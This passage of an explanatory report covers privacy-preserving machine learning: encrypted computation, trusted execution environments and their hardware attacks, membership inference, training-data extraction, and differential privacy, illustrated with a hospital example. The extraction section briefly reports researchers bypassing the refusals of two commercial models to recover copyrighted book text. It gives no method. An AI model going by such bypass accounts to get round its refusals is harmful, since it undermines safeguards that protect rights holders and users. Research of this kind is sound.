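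The authority has to be careful about which keys it issues. If it also gives the provider a key for x₁ + x₂, the provider learns that the sum is 9, and 22 − 2·9 reveals that x₁ is 4. A neural network has the same problem if the provider may read its first layer's weighted sums. With as many independent sums as inputs, the provider can solve for the whole record. The authority can decrypt everything, so some newer schemes spread its role among several parties. Xu and colleagues note that the practical schemes mostly compute weighted sums, while those for general functions remain largely theoretical.

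The methods differ in who learns the result and whom the data owner has to trust.

| Method | Who learns the result | Who creates the keys or triples | What privacy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with two servers | Whoever receives both result shares | A dealer, or the servers through a protocol | The servers and any dealer do not collude |
| MPC with three servers | Whoever receives all the result shares | The servers | At most one server is dishonest |
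| Homomorphic encryption | The holder of the secret key | Usually the data owner | A mathematical problem such as Ring-LWE is hard |
| Functional encryption | The provider, if it holds the function's key | Usually a central authority | The authority is honest and a mathematical problem is hard |

Under HE, the owner has to trust the provider only to compute correctly, as long as the provider never learns the decrypted results. A malicious provider could run a model that needs less computation and return the wrong answer, but it could not read the query. Like HE, MPC relies on hard mathematical problems for its security if the servers use garbled circuits or create their own triples.

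### Have AI systems weakened the underlying mathematics?

LWE is one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an attack found by Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed lattice-based scheme for digital signatures, but affected no system in use. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic said the attack did not extend to lattice cryptography generally.

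In November 2026, Anthropic found a faster quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The homomorphic encryption scheme CKKS relies on Ring-LWE. CIRG says that against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two current US standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. This comparison does not settle the security of homomorphic encryption, which uses different parameters. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG expects researchers to improve the quantum attack, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation it needs enough to threaten practical systems.

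Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise says that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found other weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish the details, but said that these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

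Future attacks also matter for medical data, because a provider could store Anna's encrypted query today and decrypt it years later, when her HIV status would still be sensitive.

### The cost of private inference

For a small model, the communication is negligible. If the hospitals' linear model has 10 inputs, two servers need 10 multiplications per query. With 8-byte numbers, each multiplication takes 32 bytes of messages, so the servers exchange 320 bytes per query, in addition to receiving the triples beforehand.

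Large language models require far more computing resources. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to pass a 128-token prompt through Llama 3 once, using an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and 58.9 GiB of its memory. This was 4.5 times as fast as an earlier design that they adapted to the same model and hardware. Das and colleagues collected the resource requirements of other systems, shown here for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and with projections for 70 billion.

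| System | Conditions | Time per token | Traffic per token | Projected time at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two servers and a dealer | Graphics processors, setup not counted | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s |
| PUMA, three servers | Local network at 20 gigabits per second | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 27 min |
| BumbleBee, HE and MPC between two parties | Ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
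| NEXUS, HE, averaged over 32 queries | Four A100 graphics processors | 52 s | Not listed | 7.6 min |
| NEXUS, HE, one query | Same | 28 min | Not listed | 4 hours |

Without privacy protection, a model with 70 billion parameters produces a token in tens of milliseconds on one machine with several GPUs. According to Das and colleagues, the private systems are 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. At PUMA's speed, a 200-token answer would take about nine hours.

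The systems in the table make different assumptions, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. SIGMA looks fastest, but its time excludes delivery of the dealer's keys. For a model with 70 billion parameters, sending those keys would take about 20 minutes over a fast local network, compared with 115 seconds for the computation. Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible pairs of their 62 systems.

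Individual methods are still getting faster. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines HE and MPC and reduces total time by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8 compared with earlier hybrids. However, the largest conventional model run with full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. One system reached 70 billion, but it encrypts only part of the computation.

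Network speed limits how fast the interactive systems can run, even with faster processors. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they send 18 to 58 GB per token, which takes 24 to 77 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

### From inference to training

The hospitals could feasibly train their linear model privately. With 10 inputs, each record needs about 20 multiplications, 10 for the prediction and 10 for the update. 100 passes through all 30,000 records take 60 million multiplications, which require two servers to exchange about 1.9 GB of messages, plus the triples and some extra traffic for rounding. Sending 1.9 GB takes under three minutes at 100 megabits per second. Xu and colleagues describe a system that used HE and garbled circuits to fit a regression model to millions of records.

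At Themis's speed, one H100 would take about 33 days to process a million training tokens once, and about 90,000 years to process a trillion, which is fewer than developers use for many current models. These figures cover only the predictions, and computing the updates takes about twice as much arithmetic as that. Each multiplication would also take longer, because the server would have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. Themis multiplies encrypted prompts by weights that the server can read, but after one training step on encrypted records, the weights depend on those records and have to be encrypted too. The polynomials are also harder to use in training, because their intervals come from measurements on a finished model. During training the ranges keep shifting, and the server can't see the values.

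This supports Xu and colleagues' claim that a system for private inference does not automatically provide private training. But the limit applies to specialised systems such as Themis. The underlying methods, MPC and fully homomorphic encryption, can compute any function, including a training step, so the obstacle to using them is the computation and communication they require.

The other half of their claim, that private training generally makes private inference possible, holds for the arithmetic, but the keys used in training may not suit inference as well. Suppose the hospitals train a model under HE with their own key. Only they can decrypt the provider's model, so a clinic has to encrypt its query with the hospitals' public key. Only the hospitals can then decrypt the answer, and they could also read the query if the provider sent it to them. Preventing this requires another method,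 such as multi-key HE, which can combine data encrypted under different parties' keys.

Secret sharing adapts more easily to inference. A clinic can split its query among the servers that trained the model and be the only party to receive all the shares of the result. But the servers must then remain independent for as long as the model is in use, rather than just for the few days that training might take. The clinics are also new participants, and they may cheat. Xu and colleagues mention Muse, a system designed for inference with malicious clients.

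### What remains visible

Encryption and secret sharing usually hide the data's values but not its size. Das and colleagues found that systems that protect a model's weights still tend to reveal its architecture, layer dimensions and input length. Batch size, token count and traffic volume can leak too, and researchers treat these leaks inconsistently. Fan and colleagues explicitly count the prompt's length, the running time and the model's weights as public. A provider could therefore notice that a clinic sent an unusually long patient history, or sent many queries after a local outbreak. The clinic can hide the length by padding every prompt to the same size, but this adds encrypted computation.

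MPC and HE also do not limit what a recipient can infer from the result. A clinic that gets exact scores from the hospitals' linear model can recover all its parameters with 11 queries, even if the protocol hides the weights perfectly. The clinic first sends all zeros to learn b, then sends ten queries that each set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and subtracts b from each score to get the weights. Protecting the training records from the clinics still requires differentially private noise, even if the model was trained under MPC or HE.

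## Trusted hardware run by a third party

A trusted execution environment (TEE) needs much less computation than methods that compute on encrypted data, because its processor works on readable data. The processor encrypts the data whenever they leave the chip, so the company that runs the machine should not be able to read them. The data owner has to trust the chip's maker instead, and whoever wrote the program that runs on it.

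### From encrypted memory to the release of data

Suppose the three hospitals rent a server whose AMD processor supports SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE technology. Cloud providers usually run each customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all of the virtual machine's memory. SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent, TDX, are designed to prevent this. A virtual machine they protect is called a confidential virtual machine.

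The hardware first isolates each virtual machine's memory. *SNPGuard* (2024) describes how the chip encrypts each virtual machine's data with its own AES key before writing them to the memory modules. The data are readable inside the chip, where access checks block other software from reaching them. The chip also stops the hypervisor from writing to the virtual machine's memory.

Isolation does not protect the records if the provider loads a program that copies them elsewhere. A security processor on the chip therefore computes a measurement m, a cryptographic hash of the loaded code, while the virtual machine starts. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if one bit of the code does. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, explains how a measurement can extend to software loaded later. The chip hashes the operating system's core and a small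 startup program. The startup program contains the hash of the next layer and checks that layer against it.

A hospital can now ask for proof of what is running. It sends the virtual machine a fresh random number n, called a nonce. The virtual machine creates a key pair with public key pk, and the security processor signs a report that, in simplified form, is

R = (m, v, H(pk, n)),

where v lists the versions of the chip's firmware and H is a hash function. The chip derives its signing key from v and from a secret fixed in its hardware, and AMD certifies the matching public key. This exchange is called remote attestation.

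The hospital's software checks that the signature is valid and that its certificate leads back to AMD's root key, which the software already contains. It compares m with the measurement of the training program that the hospitals agreed on, and rejects v if security fixes are missing. Finally, it recomputes H(pk, n) to confirm that the report is fresh and belongs to this connection. If every check passes, the hospital encrypts its records so that only this virtual machine can read them. If the provider already stores the records in encrypted form, the hospital can release the decryption key instead. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system for training on phone data, which automates this step with a key service that runs in TEEs.

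### What a valid report leaves open

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a computer can certify as Output = Program(Input). This establishes which program ran, but not whether the program protects anyone's privacy. The chip would sign the same kind of report for a program that emails all 30,000 records to an advertiser, since that program also has a measurement.

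Somebody therefore has to read the program and check that it matches m. If the author publishes the source code, the hospitals can look for leaks, but m is the hash of the compiled program. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because they include the time of compilation. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone can compile the source, hash the result and compare it with m.

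Millions of phone users cannot do this for every update, but a transparency log lets them benefit from the researchers who do. The log is a public list that allows new entries but no deletions. The provider logs the measurement of every version, and users' phones reject any version that is not in the log. The provider therefore cannot secretly give Anna a version that nobody else can see. It could still log a malicious program, but that would leave evidence for researchers to find.

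Many logs use a Merkle tree to make this checkable. The log's operator hashes the entries, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single root hash remains. To prove that a log of eight entries contains a given entry, the operator supplies three hashes, which the phone can combine with the entry to recompute the root. For a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. An operator that shows different logs to different people has to give them different roots, so they can detect the deception by comparing roots.

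The measurement also has to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several gaps that the security firm Trail of Bits found when it audited Meta's service before launch. The system loaded some settings after the chip had taken the measurement, so a malicious employee could have used them to add code that copied every message. The hypervisor could also have given fake devices access to protected memory by supplying a false description of the hardware. The attestation would have remained valid in both cases. Attestation reports also contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. Meta has fixed all three flaws.

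Commercial services can have similar gaps. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) checked a "private inference" service offered through the AI platform Venice. The service's attestation did not cover the model's weights or the software that ran the model. Users also could not tell whether someone had installed a key that gave an administrator full access.

Even a correct and fully measured program can leak data if the operator runs it too often. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, point out that a TEE that saves its progress to outside storage is vulnerable to rollback, where the operator gives it an older copy of the saved state. Suppose the hospitals' program releases the number of HIV-positive patients with noise of standard deviation 1.4, for ε = 1. A provider that restarts it 100 times with fresh noise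 can average the answers, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.14 and reveals the exact number, even though every run produces a valid report. Takagi and Hasegawa propose having randomly chosen clients check the saved state in each round.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Google and Meta run AI models on protected servers for requests that are too demanding for a phone, and they promise users roughly the same privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the service of that name (PCC) in 2024 with the promise that only the user can access the data. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) announced Google's service of the same name, which aims to match the privacy of processing on the device. Meta promises that messages sent to its Private Processing system do not become available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else.

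The companies differ in how many separate parties would have to fail or cooperate for that promise to break.

| System | Makers of the main chips | Operator of the machines | Author of the code | Who checks the server's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC in Apple's data centres | Apple | Apple | Apple | The user's device |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, Nvidia and Google | Google | Apple, with Google for the host software | The user's device |
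| Google Private AI Compute | AMD and Google | Google | Google | Google's servers |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD and Nvidia | Meta | Meta | The user's device |

Apple originally controlled all of PCC, but in June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and an append-only ledger lists every Google machine in the system. Apple says it will publish all the binaries (compiled programs) and give researchers access to live machines in a special research mode. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the software hosting the virtual machines is open source. However, when Apple announced the expansion, it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

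Outside reviews of PCC have been narrower. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), which involved the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers the company's controls over how it sets up PCC machines for a period that ended in April 2026, before the move to Google Cloud. Such a review concerns a company's procedures and does not replace a search for flaws in the code. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a company blog post, reports one such flaw in the first program that runs when a PCC machine starts.

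With Google's service, Google's own system, rather than the phone, checks the chip's report. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, their review for the security firm NCC Group. The phone encrypts the request with a public key built into its software. Google's key store lets a server use the matching private key only if Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks on Google's network, has checked the server's attestation. The user therefore relies on Google to check its own servers. At the time of the review, in November 2025, Google published the hashes of its server programs but was still planning to let outsiders inspect the attestation.

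The NCC Group review took 100 person-days and did not cover the underlying AMD platform or the phone apps. The reviewers found that an attacker might use timing to identify users despite the relay that hides their network addresses, but considered this hard to exploit. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes it difficult to identify them this way. Trail of Bits also lists a September 2026 audit of the service's server-side memory.

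Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects well against malicious employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data. They call this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to extract data. Any chip maker could do this, but Google designs the chips that run the model, operates the machines and writes the code, so it would not need another company's help.

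Meta's users depend on more outside parties. Their phones check the attestation directly and require proof that the software is in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. This log is not a Merkle tree, so its reliability depends on Cloudflare's signatures. Another company, Fastly, relays requests so that Meta does not see the user's network address, as NCC Group (2025) describes in a separate review. Eligible researchers can inspect the binaries but not the models or their system prompts (standing instructions). Users can export a record of what their phone sent and the attestation it received.

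Trail of Bits' audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. One severe issue was that the servers did not verify the Nvidia GPUs' attestation, and another was that outsiders could not rebuild the server software to check it. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones open. Meta's white paper now describes a GPU check, but in April 2026 Trail of Bits still called full reproducibility a challenge.

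Meta's white paper also describes an intended exception to its promise. If an answer needs recent information, the model can write up to five search queries of at most 100 characters each. These leave the TEE in readable form and pass through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to them, and users can see the queries or turn web search off. But if Anna asks about a new HIV drug, the drug's name may leave the TEE even though the attestation is valid and the code is working as designed.

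### Speed and side channels

A TEE does the same arithmetic as an ordinary computer, so the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data on their way in and out. For AI models on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, those data are a small part of the traffic. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 16 GB, and the GPU may have to read all of it for every token. Encryption does not slow these reads, because Hopper does not encrypt the GPU's own memory. Only data that move between the processor and the GPU need encryption, and a thousand-word prompt is a few kilobytes. Google says that the infrastructure behind Private AI Compute can serve its models at millions of queries per second, a rate far beyond what homomorphic encryption can reach.

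Part of this speed comes from weaker protection. Hopper also leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Meta acknowledges that someone might intercept user data there, but argues that the links are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt these links.

Encryption also does not hide when and where a program reads memory. Side-channel attacks use such indirect signs, and Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) note in *TENNOR* that TEEs do not defend against most classes of them. Suppose a program looks up each word of a clinic's query in a table. A host that can see which part of the table the program reads may be able to work out the word. Trail of Bits noted a possible leak of this kind in the step where Meta's system splits text into tokens.

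A program can hide these patterns by accessing memory in the same way regardless of the data. The simplest version reads the entire table for every lookup, which is very slow if the table is large. Qu and colleagues developed a faster method for training networks with hundreds of thousands of outputs inside Intel TDX. It was 13 to 470 times as fast as a general-purpose method and cut one training run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. The method does not protect against attackers who measure timing or power consumption.

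### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that read or manipulate the traffic between a processor and its memory modules. Each requires physical access to install a device called an interposer between the two. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two worked on Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to the current standard, DDR5.

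The attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose one block of memory holds only a patient's HIV result, 0 or 1. Its ciphertext can take only two values, so an observer who knows one patient's result can read the result of every other patient whose data pass through that block, without the key. WireTap builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their data. Battering RAM instead makes several addresses refer to the same place in memory, which also lets the attacker extract secrets.

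TEE.fail used equipment that cost under $1,000, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With an attestation key, an attacker can sign a report R containing any measurement. The hospitals' software would accept the report even if the machine were running a program that copied their records. The stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection, since they let an attacker run AI workloads without any TEE, according to SecurityWeek.

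A real fix would need new encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's earlier SGX technology for personal computers resisted this class of attack because it encrypted data differently on every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

Later attacks did not need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware describes as a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. It gives a malicious cloud host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and lets it forge attestation reports. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to use software alone to extract a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip combines this secret with its firmware version to make its signing key, so an attacker who has the secret can pass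 off a vulnerable machine as fully updated. AMD can patch the flaws that expose the secret, but a patch cannot replace a leaked secret because it is fixed in the hardware.

### When the provider owns the building

Intel says it still considers physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Customers could easily have expected protection from such attacks, since *SNPGuard* describes SEV-SNP as protecting against an attacker with physical access, and Meta quotes an industry group's definition of a TEE, which includes protection from anyone who can reach the hardware.

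The chip makers' position is reasonable if the data owner controls the building. Hospital A could run the server in a locked room and use the TEE to protect against hackers. But if the hospitals rent the server, the provider decides who enters the room, and the TEE was supposed to protect the data from the provider. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confidential Federated Computations* that their design preserves privacy as long as either the chip maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. A provider that can install an interposer may be able to defeat both conditions. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks partly because these require great sophistication, but TEE.fail's low cost has weakened that reason.

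On current hardware, a TEE can protect the hospitals from remote intruders, other customers and administrators who have no access to the machines, if the software has no exploitable flaws. It does not protect them from a malicious provider that tampers with its own servers. The hospitals could not detect this tampering through attestation, because a stolen key produces valid signatures. In Xu and colleagues' terms, a TEE can offer primary local privacy, apart from side channels, but not enhanced local privacy.

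Providers can limit the damage from an extracted attestation key. If users' devices accept any genuine chip, an outsider could buy a server, extract its key and pose as the provider. Trail of Bits found this weakness in Meta's system, and Meta now logs the identities of its authorised machines. The log stops outsiders but not Meta, which owns the machines on it. Hiding users' identities during routing makes it harder to direct a particular person's request to a compromised machine, but the provider could still collect the requests that arrive there. Meta's white paper excludes attacks that defeat attestation because, it argues, they would require collusion with the hardware vendors, but TEE.fail showed that attestation keys can be extracted without the vendors' help.

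Apple's arrangement with Google separates the roles better, because Google owns the building but does not decide which software users' devices accept. For critical components, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to fake the attestation. How much this protects users from Google depends on which vendors those are. If they are Intel and Google, whose Titan chip is part of the system, Google would control one vendor's attestation and have physical access to the other's hardware.

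## Protecting training data from the model's users

Encrypted computation and trusted hardware can hide the hospitals' records from the provider, but they produce essentially the same model as unprotected training would. Suppose the model starts with a weight of zero for the rare mutation that only Anna has. Only her record can change that weight. As long as the predicted risk stays between 0 and 1, training raises the weight if she is HIV-positive and lowers it if she is negative. A clinic can submit two invented patients who differ only in the mutation and learn her test result from which one gets the higher risk.

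### Membership inference

Most leaks are less clear-cut. A model usually fits its training records slightly better than new ones, and membership inference exploits the difference. The attacker already has Anna's record and wants to know whether the hospitals trained the model on it. If they did, she must have taken an HIV test at one of three known hospitals. If the hospitals had trained a model only on HIV-positive patients, for instance to predict their response to a drug, her membership would reveal her diagnosis.

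The simplest attack submits the record and guesses "member" if the model's loss, a measure of its error, is low. But a typical patient's record has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. The strongest attacks correct for this by training many reference models on similar data, some with Anna's record and some without. Suppose her record has an average loss of 0.20 in the models trained with it and 0.50 in those trained without it, and that losses in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the hospitals' model gives a loss of 0.25, that value is about 20 times (e³) as likely if her record was in the training data. An attacker who initially put the probability that it was at 50% would raise it to about 95%.

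Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models, which may be trained on a text only once among trillions of tokens. Some early studies reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. However, these studies used texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and style, and some classifiers that didn't use the model at all did better than the attacks.

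Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the attacks were weak or the models were hard to attack. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each attack. With one pass through the data, under the usual training conditions, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Ten passes raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters. The hospitals would probably make many passes through their 30,000 records, so the low figures for a single pass should not reassure them. The hospitals' linear model has too few parameters to fit most individual records closely, but a neural network could.

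Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner test on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The institute's own model had seen the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it was an ideal reference, which no real attacker would have. For documents seen once, the attack using this reference reached an AUC of 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it caught only 3.8% of members, or 8.8% with a refined score. With the unrefined score, about 79% of flagged documents would be members if half of all candidates were, but only about 4% if one in a hundred were. Attacks without a reference model performed close to chance.

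However, evidence accumulates across documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A realistic attacker who trained a reference model from the published recipe would need 14 pairs. An outsider might therefore be able to show that a model trained on hospital A's archive without being able to tell whether it trained on a particular letter. Repetition also helps the attacker. Most papers became detectable, at the same 1% false-positive rate, after somewhere between four and eight copies.

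A failed attack doesn't prove that Anna's information is safe. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a lightly edited text can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. If the model was trained on an edited copy of her letter, the original would count as a non-member even though the model had learned its contents.

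### Training-data extraction

An extraction attack recovers the training text itself. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards, after which the best runs recovered 95.8% and 4.0% of the book, respectively. Most experiments with the study's 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

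A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, in whole or in quotations, so these results are weak evidence about a letter that appears once. Hayes and colleagues attacked a model that had been trained once on each of a set of ordinary web texts. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently flagged as members of the training data, 713 were members. Yet even the easiest of those would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% probability. A developer who tests only for extraction can therefore miss a membership leak.

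### DP-SGD step by step

Differential privacy limits both kinds of attack. Let S in the definition be the set of models that would make the attacker say "member". Then

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

With a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the limit is above 100%. The refined attack on OLMo 2, which was trained without differential privacy, identified 8.8% of members, slightly above the limit for ε = 2. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 8.8% is one attack's average over many documents, while the limit applies to every attack and to even the most exposed record.

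The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each step has five parts:

1. Sample a batch. The program includes each record independently with a small probability q. With q = 0.01, the hospitals' batches contain about 300 of the 30,000 records.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C. This is called clipping.
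3. Add the clipped gradients and put Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC on every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size B and update the parameters.
5. Record the privacy loss and stop when the budget runs out.

With learning rate η and a list Z of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the update is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (η/B) · (Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + σC·Z), where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

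Suppose a model has two parameters, C = 1, σ = 1, and the batch holds only Anna and Ben. Anna's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). Ben's is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.7, 1.2), the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.6) and the average is (0.1, 0.8), instead of (0.45, 0.2) without noise. Two patients are too few for a useful average, but in a batch of 300 the noise in each number of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.003. Without clipping, Anna's gradient could have any length, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

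Random sampling makes the guarantee stronger, because an observer doesn't know which steps used Anna's record. If a step satisfies ε₀ for the records in its batch, it satisfies ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) for the whole dataset. With ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.01, the formula gives 0.017. A thousand steps, or ten passes through the data, add up to 17 by basic composition. The tighter theorem used earlier for a hundred releases gives about 3.1, if the hospitals accept an extra δ of one in a million. Specialised privacy accounting software usually finds an even lower total.

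### Trusting whoever trains the model

DP-SGD is a form of central differential privacy. Whoever runs it sees every raw record and has to clip the gradients, draw the noise and keep the batches secret. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes differential privacy as a property of the process that produces a release, so the clinics cannot confirm it by inspecting the finished weights. Outside tests can expose some false claims about ε but cannot prove a true one. The guarantee also covers only the release, and a breach of the raw data completely nullifies it, as Near and colleagues warn.

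The hospitals could publish every intermediate version of the model, called a checkpoint, without weakening the privacy guarantee. The standard analysis adds up the privacy loss from every noisy gradient as if the hospitals had published them all. Anyone with those gradients and the starting parameters could compute every checkpoint, so by immunity to post-processing, the same ε and δ cover all the checkpoints together.

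If developers publish only the last checkpoint, the true privacy loss may be smaller than if they publish them all, because the noise in later steps helps hide earlier ones. For convex problems, where any local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum, Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar proved in 2022 that under certain conditions the privacy loss stops growing after enough steps. Fitting a linear model with squared error is convex, but training a neural network generally isn't. In 2024, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai constructed non-convex examples in which the last model reveals as much as all the checkpoints combined. Developers of neural networks therefore can't claim a smaller ε just because they kept the earlier checkpoints secret.

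### PATE

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), developed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, adds noise to votes instead of gradients. Suppose the hospitals split their records into 100 groups of 300 and train a separate model, called a teacher, on each group. The teachers then vote on whether each record in a set of unlabelled, non-sensitive records is high-risk. The hospitals add noise to the vote counts, publish only the winning label for each record, and use the labelled records to train a new model, called the student. The clinics receive only the student.

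Anna's record is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. With two possible labels, adding Laplace noise with λ = 10 to the number of "high" votes gives ε = 0.1 per label. If 78 of the 100 teachers vote "high", the noise produces the wrong label about 3% of the time. If only 52 do, the error rate is 41%, so the method works best when the teachers agree. A hundred labels give a total of ε = 10 by basic composition. Papernot and colleagues reduced this total with an analysis that counts less privacy loss when agreement is strong, and a later version releases a label only when enough teachers agree.

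PATE doesn't require clipping, and the teachers can be any kind of model. It suits the hospitals fairly well, because each could train about 33 teachers on its own machines and send out only their votes. Whoever counts the votes still has to add the noise honestly. PATE also needs suitable unlabelled data, and it is poorly suited to generating text, because every token would require a vote among many thousands of options.

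### What one unit of privacy covers

A guarantee protects a certain amount of data, called the unit of privacy. For the hospitals, it could be one test record or everything about one patient. Language model developers often protect a fixed-length sequence of tokens. Near and colleagues warn that guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out that protecting each record separately gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records.

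The difference can be enormous. VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD, has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. If every copy fits in one sequence, the general rule for k changed units gives

ε′ = kε = 14 and δ′ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

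That ε is as large as Apple's daily budget on iOS 10. For 13 sequences, δ′ exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no useful bound for someone who has written a long blog. This is a worst-case calculation, and the actual leak may be much smaller. But "ε = 2" does not mean that each person whose writing was used to train VaultGemma has a guarantee of 2.

### The cost in quality

VaultGemma has about a billion parameters and was the largest open language model pretrained with DP when Google released it. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

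| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
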